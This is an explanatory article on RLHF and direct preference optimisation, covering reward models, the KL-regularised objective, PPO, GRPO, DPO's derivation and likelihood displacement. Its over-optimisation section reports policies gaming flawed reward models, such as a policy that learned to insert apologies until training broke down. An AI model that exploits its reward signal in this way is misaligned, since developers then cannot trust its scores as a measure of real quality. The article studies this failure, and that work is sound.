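# RLHF and Direct Preference Methods, and Whether Either Can Learn from Negative Examples Alone

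## Human preference data and the objective both methods share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers usually start with a model that has learned to continue text of every kind, then train it further to answer questions helpfully and safely. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to mark the responses they prefer. In RLHF, these judgements train a second network, the *reward model*, which scores responses. The developers then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. Direct preference methods skip the second network and train the language model on the judgements themselves. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

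RLHF and direct preference methods look very different in code, but both can use the same data, usually rest on the same assumption about how people choose, and aim at the same optimum.

### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ gives the probability of the whole response:

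$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model predicts one token at a time, but it also defines a probability distribution over complete responses, because the token probabilities multiply. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and then gives a full stop 0.9, the response "Paris." has probability 0.72 (leaving out the token that ends the response). In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions is called a *policy*, written $\pi$. In RLHF the action is usually the entire response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the problem up this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of RLHF to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters.

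Training uses the logarithm of this probability, which can replace the probability itself because the two rise together. Using the logarithm avoids numbers too small for a computer to store. A response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which rounds to zero in single precision, while its natural logarithm is −138.6. The logarithm also turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token contributes its own term and the training step can compute each token's share separately.

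The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so training that lowers the probability of one response raises the probability of others, even if those responses are not good.

In the strict usage, training is *on-policy* when the current policy produces the training responses, and *off-policy* when they come from another model, human writers or an earlier version of the policy. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* record a looser usage, common among people who work on preference data, in which responses also count as on-policy if they come from the checkpoint that the developers are about to train.

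The distinction matters in practice because judgements only cover the sort of response that people saw. As the policy changes, so does the text it produces, and the old judgements become a poorer guide. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by comparing a policy trained with continually refreshed labels against one trained only with labels on the original model's output. Labellers preferred the policy with refreshed labels 71% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts. The two did about equally well at continuing a passage in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, perhaps because those tasks need so little data. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more pairs during training as standard practice, for the same reason.

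### What labellers provide

The usual unit of data is the *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to the same prompt. A labeller marks one as preferred (*chosen*) and the other as dispreferred (*rejected*). Ziegler and colleagues used a variant in which the labeller picked the best of four responses. They had tried asking for absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

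Comparisons are noisy too. On some of the four-way choices, the researchers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the response labeled "chosen" is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

A labeller can instead judge a single response, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or a rating from 1 to 5. Applications can gather such labels from ordinary users, and some direct methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), train on them without paired responses. A thumbs-down marks one response as bad but does not identify a better one. In negative-only supervision, people supply only negative labels like this.

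The most informative kind of judgement is a written *demonstration*. A person writes a good answer, and supervised fine-tuning, which normally comes before any preference training, raises the log-probability of each token in it. A demonstration gives the model a complete target but no example of what to avoid. Demonstrations are also the most laborious judgements to collect, since most people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. This is much of the reason for collecting preferences.

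### From comparisons to rewards

To learn from pairs, both methods need some link between the choices people make and the quality of the responses. Nearly all the work uses the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of response $A$ beating response $B$ depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

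The function $\sigma$ is the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If $A$'s reward is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 2, to 88%. The model therefore allows for labellers who disagree or change their minds.

The predicted choice between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the predictions unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply identical preferences if they differ only by an amount $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone. No amount of pairwise data can therefore determine whether a response is good in absolute terms, only how it ranks against others.

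The assumption is a simplification. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that real preferences depart from it because they drift during labelling, depend on framing, and can be cyclic. The model cannot represent cyclic preferences. If people prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, then $A$'s number would have to be larger than $B$'s, $B$'s larger than $C$'s, and $C$'s larger than $A$'s, which is impossible.

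### The objective

Even when the reward is known, choosing the policy with the highest expected reward works badly. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this policy puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response, or splits it among several if they tie. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With a learned reward, the policy may also find strange text that the reward model happens to overrate.

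The remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a fixed earlier model, the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Developers estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Swapping $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ changes the result, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. In this direction, the penalty is largest when the policy often produces text that the reference model would almost never produce.

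The shared objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. For Ziegler and colleagues the penalty did more than guard against exploitation of the reward model. Their labellers judged only the style of a continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

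The reward $r$ in this formula can come from an automatic check of correctness instead of from people. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that training with these *verifiable rewards* has the same objective. It also cautions that the algorithms used in practice optimise approximations to it.

### The solution

Unusually for a problem in machine learning, this one has an exact answer. For a single prompt, define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

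$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see that $\pi^*$ is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Now put this expression in place of $r$ in the objective. The terms in $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, which leaves

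$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues give essentially this argument in an appendix. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising a model's output during generation, gets the same answer using a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the objective is strictly concave, so the maximiser is unique.

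Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ serves as the evidence, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In their view, the KL penalty is central to the method rather than a safety feature added to reward maximisation, because it makes the training target a whole distribution.

The optimum $\pi^*$ is hard to reach in practice for two reasons. The proof covers all possible distributions, but a real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. Also, $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum directly.

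### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their rewards $r$ are 0, 1 and −1. With $\beta = 1$, multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, $0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.815$ and $0.2 \times 0.368 = 0.074$. These add up to $Z = 1.389$, and dividing by $Z$ gives the new probabilities 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

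| Response | Reference | Reward | $\beta = 10$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.20 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

At $\beta = 1$ this optimum scores about 0.33 on the objective, which is an expected reward of 0.53 minus a divergence of 0.21. Leaving the reference model unchanged scores 0.10. Always giving response B scores −0.20, worse than not training at all, because its divergence of 1.20 exceeds the full reward of 1.

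As $\beta$ grows, the optimum returns to the reference model. As it shrinks towards zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward response. The ratio between any two responses shows how the trade works:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi^*(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \; e^{(r(x,A) - r(x,B))/\beta}.$$

Again, only the difference in reward between two responses matters. If the reference model makes one response a million times less likely than another, the rarer response needs a reward about $13.8\beta$ higher to become equally likely. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero can never appear.

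Some recent training recipes set $\beta$ to zero. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 dropped the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. In TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made breakdowns in training less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out. He connects the trend with verifiable rewards, which are much harder for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. The formula for $\pi^*$ no longer describes the target of such recipes, but it remains the natural starting point when the reward comes from human judgement.

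### Two ways to the optimum, and a harder case

RLHF estimates $r$ from the preference pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to search for $\pi^*$. DPO uses the equation that expresses the reward in terms of the policy to fit the policy to the pairs in one step. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) treats both as ways to optimise the same KL-regularised objective and analyses how far each falls short of the optimum. The choice would hardly matter with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and networks that could represent any function, so the first question is which method works better under real conditions.

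The other question is whether either method can reach the objective's optimum when people label only bad examples, or whether making bad responses less likely also damages the good ones. The optimum is still well defined. In the example above, if response C gets a reward of −1 and the other two get 0, the optimal probabilities of A, B and C at $\beta = 1$ are 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. C loses more than half its probability, while A and B keep their ratio of five to three. Korbak and colleagues describe the extreme case of a model that must never curse. Its target distribution gives every text containing a curse word a probability of zero and keeps all other texts in their original proportions, so their quality does not suffer. But the Bradley–Terry model learns from comparisons, and a bad example on its own does not provide one.

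## How RLHF works with an explicit reward model

RLHF gets its comparisons by asking people to rank several responses that a model wrote to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues developed the method in 2017 on simulated robots and Atari games, and Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to train language models to summarise. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues then applied it to general instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Their three stages became the standard recipe: fine-tune on demonstrations, fit a reward model to rankings, and optimise the policy against the reward model.

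### From demonstrations to rankings

Lambert uses Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, to show how a model behaves before fine-tuning. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produces the right name and then unrelated text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and calendar facts.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts, making 16 passes over the data. After the first pass, the model got worse at predicting held-out demonstrations, but the later passes still improved people's ratings of its answers.

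In the second stage, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. The fine-tuned models generated most of these responses. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The whole set therefore contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, and took much less labour than collecting each pair separately.

### Fitting the reward model

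To build the reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took a fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number, $r_\phi(x, y)$. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big).$$

The loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeller's choice. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8, the predicted probability of the choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is 0.37. If the labeller had picked the other response, the probability would have been 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

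Training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, and the gradient of the loss has the same magnitude for both scores. That magnitude is one minus the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred, so it is 0.31 in this example and falls to about 0.05 when the gap between the scores reaches 3.

Each response in a ranking of $K$ responses appears in $K-1$ pairs, so the pairs overlap. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt in one step. The loss doesn't determine the overall level of the scores, so they shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero.

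The reward model predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data it was trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement on ordinary pairs.

### Turning scores into updates

The third stage changes the policy. Since nobody can compute the optimal policy directly, developers search for it by trial: sample responses, score them, and make the better ones more likely. The score includes the KL penalty,

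$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters.

Choosing a token is a discrete step, so nobody can differentiate the score through it as they would in ordinary training. The method called REINFORCE, which Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, credit to Williams (1992), gets round this by differentiating the probabilities instead. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

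$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

(The penalty inside $R$ also depends on $\theta$, but the extra term averages to zero.) In practice, the developer samples a response, computes the direction that would raise its log-probability, and moves the parameters in that direction in proportion to the response's score. If the score is negative, the parameters move the opposite way.

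This estimate is right on average but very noisy. In the earlier worked example, the three responses have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Adding 10 to their rewards gives 10, 11 and 9 and leaves the preferences unchanged. But plain REINFORCE then raises the probability of whichever response it samples, including the worst, and favours the best only by giving its update slightly more weight.

Subtracting a *baseline*, such as the expected reward of 10.1, fixes this. The responses then get −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1, and the update lowers the probability of anything worse than average. The difference between a response's reward and the baseline is its *advantage*. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not bias the update, because the probabilities add up to one and so the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ is zero. But it makes the update much less noisy. Suppose the policy has one adjustable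 number (a logit) for each response. The average update to the best response's logit is 0.27 with or without the baseline, but the standard deviation of an estimate from one sampled response falls from 4.9 to 0.26.

### PPO's clipped update and value network

Generating text is slow, so it is tempting to take several training steps on each batch of responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observe that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large changes. Their algorithm, PPO, limits how much the policy can gain from moving away from the version that wrote the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For each token it computes the ratio

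$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage, $y_{<t}$ is the response so far, and clip confines the ratio to the stated range. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that had probability 0.10 when sampled earns nothing extra for rising above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or for falling below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. The minimum covers the case in which an update has gone the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has dropped to 0.07, the unclipped term applies and the objective still pulls it back up.

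On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the clipped objective averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39. None of these tasks involved language, but reusing a batch causes the same problem when training a language model.

Clipping restrains how far each round of updates moves the policy from where it was at the start of that round. Many small rounds can still move the policy far from the reference model, so clipping does not replace the KL penalty.

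PPO also needs an advantage for every token, but the reward model only scores finished responses. According to Zhong and colleagues, common implementations assign the reward model's score to the last token and apply the KL penalty at every token. A second network, the *value network* or critic, predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the response so far. Ignoring the KL penalty, the simplest estimate of a token's advantage is the finished response's score minus the value network's prediction before that token. If the prediction is 0.5 and the score is 1.2, the advantage is 0.7. The value network is trained alongside the policy to minimize its squared prediction error. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from a copy of the reward model.

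### GRPO and the memory bill

The value network is expensive, and it is also hard to train, since it has to make a prediction at every token from one score at the end. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the AI company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops it. GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, scores them, and uses the group's mean as the baseline:

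$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in a response gets the same advantage. If four responses score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. DeepSeek used groups of 64 responses for each mathematics question, kept PPO's clipping, and moved the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

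Dividing by the standard deviation means that small differences in score can push the policy as strongly as large ones. Scores of 1.02, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.00 give exactly the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, even though the smaller differences may be pure noise in the reward model. If all the scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that this happens with automatic checks whenever every sample solves the problem or none does. GRPO has nevertheless spread well beyond mathematics, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using it in that model's general post-training.

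The networks that the policy step has to keep in memory are:

| Network | Job | Trained in this step? | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reference model | Supplies the KL penalty | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Value network | Predicts reward from partial responses | Yes | Yes | No |

Some sources count three networks for PPO instead of four. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, leaves out the reward model. For the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters, the four networks had about 362 billion parameters in total. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and value network at 6 billion each, after finding that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Dropping the value network usually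 saves a lot of memory, because it is typically about as large as the policy and training it also requires memory for gradients and the optimiser's running statistics. An automatic check of correctness replaces the reward model, and setting $\beta$ to zero removes the reference model.

### What the reward model adds

The reward model can score responses that no person has read. InstructGPT's third stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy wrote responses to them, and the reward model scored each one. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an advantage of PPO, which can learn from prompts alone and from responses outside the preference data. The policy also gets feedback on its current mistakes rather than on those of an earlier model.

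Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, trained with all three stages, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt containing examples 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The test prompts came from people using earlier InstructGPT models, which may have favoured the new ones, but the results barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning alone accounted for part of the gain, and PPO improved the results further.

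Training also lowered the policy's scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of this decline by mixing in updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text, which hardly affected the labellers' preferences.

### Over-optimisation

The reward model can score unfamiliar text, but those scores are unreliable. Its 70% accuracy was measured on pairs much like those it trained on. Optimisation pushes the policy towards whatever responses score highest, including those the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy learned to include apologies and kept doing so until the training run broke down.

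Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this develops. Human labels would have cost too much for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model.

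The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the gold score under PPO with

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for a given setup. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. If the formula holds that far out, the entire gain has gone by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times as large. They also tested *best-of-n* sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws $n$ responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. There the curve was $d(a - bd)$, with different constants. They had chosen this form from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

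Proxies did better when they were larger or trained on more data, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons they barely beat chance. A larger policy did not exploit the proxy any more than a smaller one. Independent random error in the proxy score, the simplest explanation Gao and colleagues work through, would slow the rise in true reward but not reverse it. If the true reward and the error are both normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any apparent gain is real. The decline must therefore come from a worse kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

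More surprisingly, the KL penalty did not raise the peak gold score in their experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a penalty just stopped the policy earlier on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) holds that the penalty considerably reduces exploitation but also restricts what the policy can learn. This is compatible with their result, since stopping early does both.

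More human data helps, but the returns diminish quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, varying the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. Doubling $M$ from 300,000 would raise $\sqrt{\log M}$ by less than 3%.

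They also derive a ceiling on the gain from a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that suit a given prompt. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $n$ normal draws lies only about $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above the average. In practice, $K$ should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data, because a smaller $K$ wastes labels and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

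The evidence for slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The researchers also increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts. Some of the early improvement may therefore have come from more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. The policies were also idealised, because the researchers selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training one. No humans provided labels.

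Developers can also retrain the reward model on the policy's latest responses. *DeepSeekMath* did this in one variant, mixing in 10% of older data so that the reward model kept what it had learned. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that such retraining slows over-optimisation, but that each round brings a smaller gain. It also describes reward models that write out their reasoning before they give a score. These beat simpler ones on validation tests, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy trained against them. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence of how reliable it will be under optimisation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the finished policy with fresh human judgements and adversarial prompts. The survey also reports that DPO, which has no separate reward model,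 deteriorates in a similar way as the policy moves further from the reference model.

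## How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on the observation that a reward and its optimal policy determine each other, up to a constant for each prompt. A developer who only wants the policy can therefore fit it to the preference pairs directly.

### The derivation

The derivation starts from the earlier expression for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

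The first term is easy to compute for any given policy: run the policy and the reference model on the response and subtract their log-probabilities. Nobody can compute the second, but the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards. For a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, that difference is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \beta \log Z(x).$$

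$Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, which the two responses share, so the two $\beta \log Z(x)$ terms cancel. Putting the rest into the logistic function gives the probability of the labeller's choice:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The reward has disappeared, and the only unknown is the optimal policy. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and adjusts $\theta$ to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

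$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

$\hat r_\theta$ is the *implicit reward*. The DPO loss is RLHF's reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's score.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for an unrestricted policy, rewards of this special form can represent the preferences implied by any reward function. In the earlier example with three responses and $\beta = 1$, the rewards were 0, 1 and −1, and $\log Z$ was 0.33. Subtracting 0.33 from each gives −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33, which imply the same preferences and are exactly the optimal policy's implicit rewards. Every reward function has one shifted version like this, for which $Z(x) = 1$.

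In practice, DPO looks like supervised fine-tuning on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. Ideally, these responses come from the reference model. When developers use a public dataset from an unknown model, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen responses and using the resulting model as the reference. DPO training involves no sampling and uses only two of PPO's four networks, the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once and store them.

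### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big].$$

Training moves against this gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. As in reward-model training, the $\sigma$ factor weights each pair by the probability currently given to the wrong choice. It is 0.95 when the rejected response's implicit reward is higher by 3. Pairs in the wrong order therefore influence training most, and a pair's influence shrinks as the policy learns it. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, training could make the language model degenerate.

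The loss has no separate KL term, so $\beta$ restrains the policy only by setting how quickly a pair's weight in the gradient falls as the policy learns to favor the preferred response. Every pair starts at a weight of 0.5 because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. With $\beta = 1$, the weight falls to 0.05 once the preferred response's log-ratio exceeds the rejected one's by 3. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gap has to reach 30, so the policy can move much further from the reference model before the pair has little effect.

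### How both responses can become less likely

If a pair's log-ratios are +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times its reference probability and the rejected response about a twentieth of its own. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.62, and the loss is 0.47.

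If the log-ratios are instead −5 and −10, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.0, so the margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.47. But the chosen response is now about 150 times less likely than under the reference model. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which do not appear in the loss.

During DPO training, the average log-probability of the chosen responses can fall along with the loss, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. If the policy were a table with a separate adjustable logit for every response, a small gradient step on one pair would always make the chosen response more likely. But in a neural network the responses share parameters, so making the rejected response less likely can also make a similar chosen response less likely.

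To score the possible next tokens, a language model computes a vector from the text so far (the hidden embedding) and takes its inner product with each token's vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. In a simplified case, the token vectors differ only along a yes–no axis, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. "No" minus "Never" is then +1, which points towards "Yes". If "No", "Yes" and "Never" start with probabilities 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, a step of one unit changes them to 0.53, 0.46 and 0.01. "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, so the loss has fallen, but "Yes" has gained the probability that the other two lost.

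Razin and colleagues saw this happen in real models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, answered with a single token. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred token, they trained each model with DPO on just one prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts. The preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its worst point:

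| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of yes |

The last row shows the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the probability moved to tokens with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues also point out that DPO has improved many models on general benchmarks, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in those models too.

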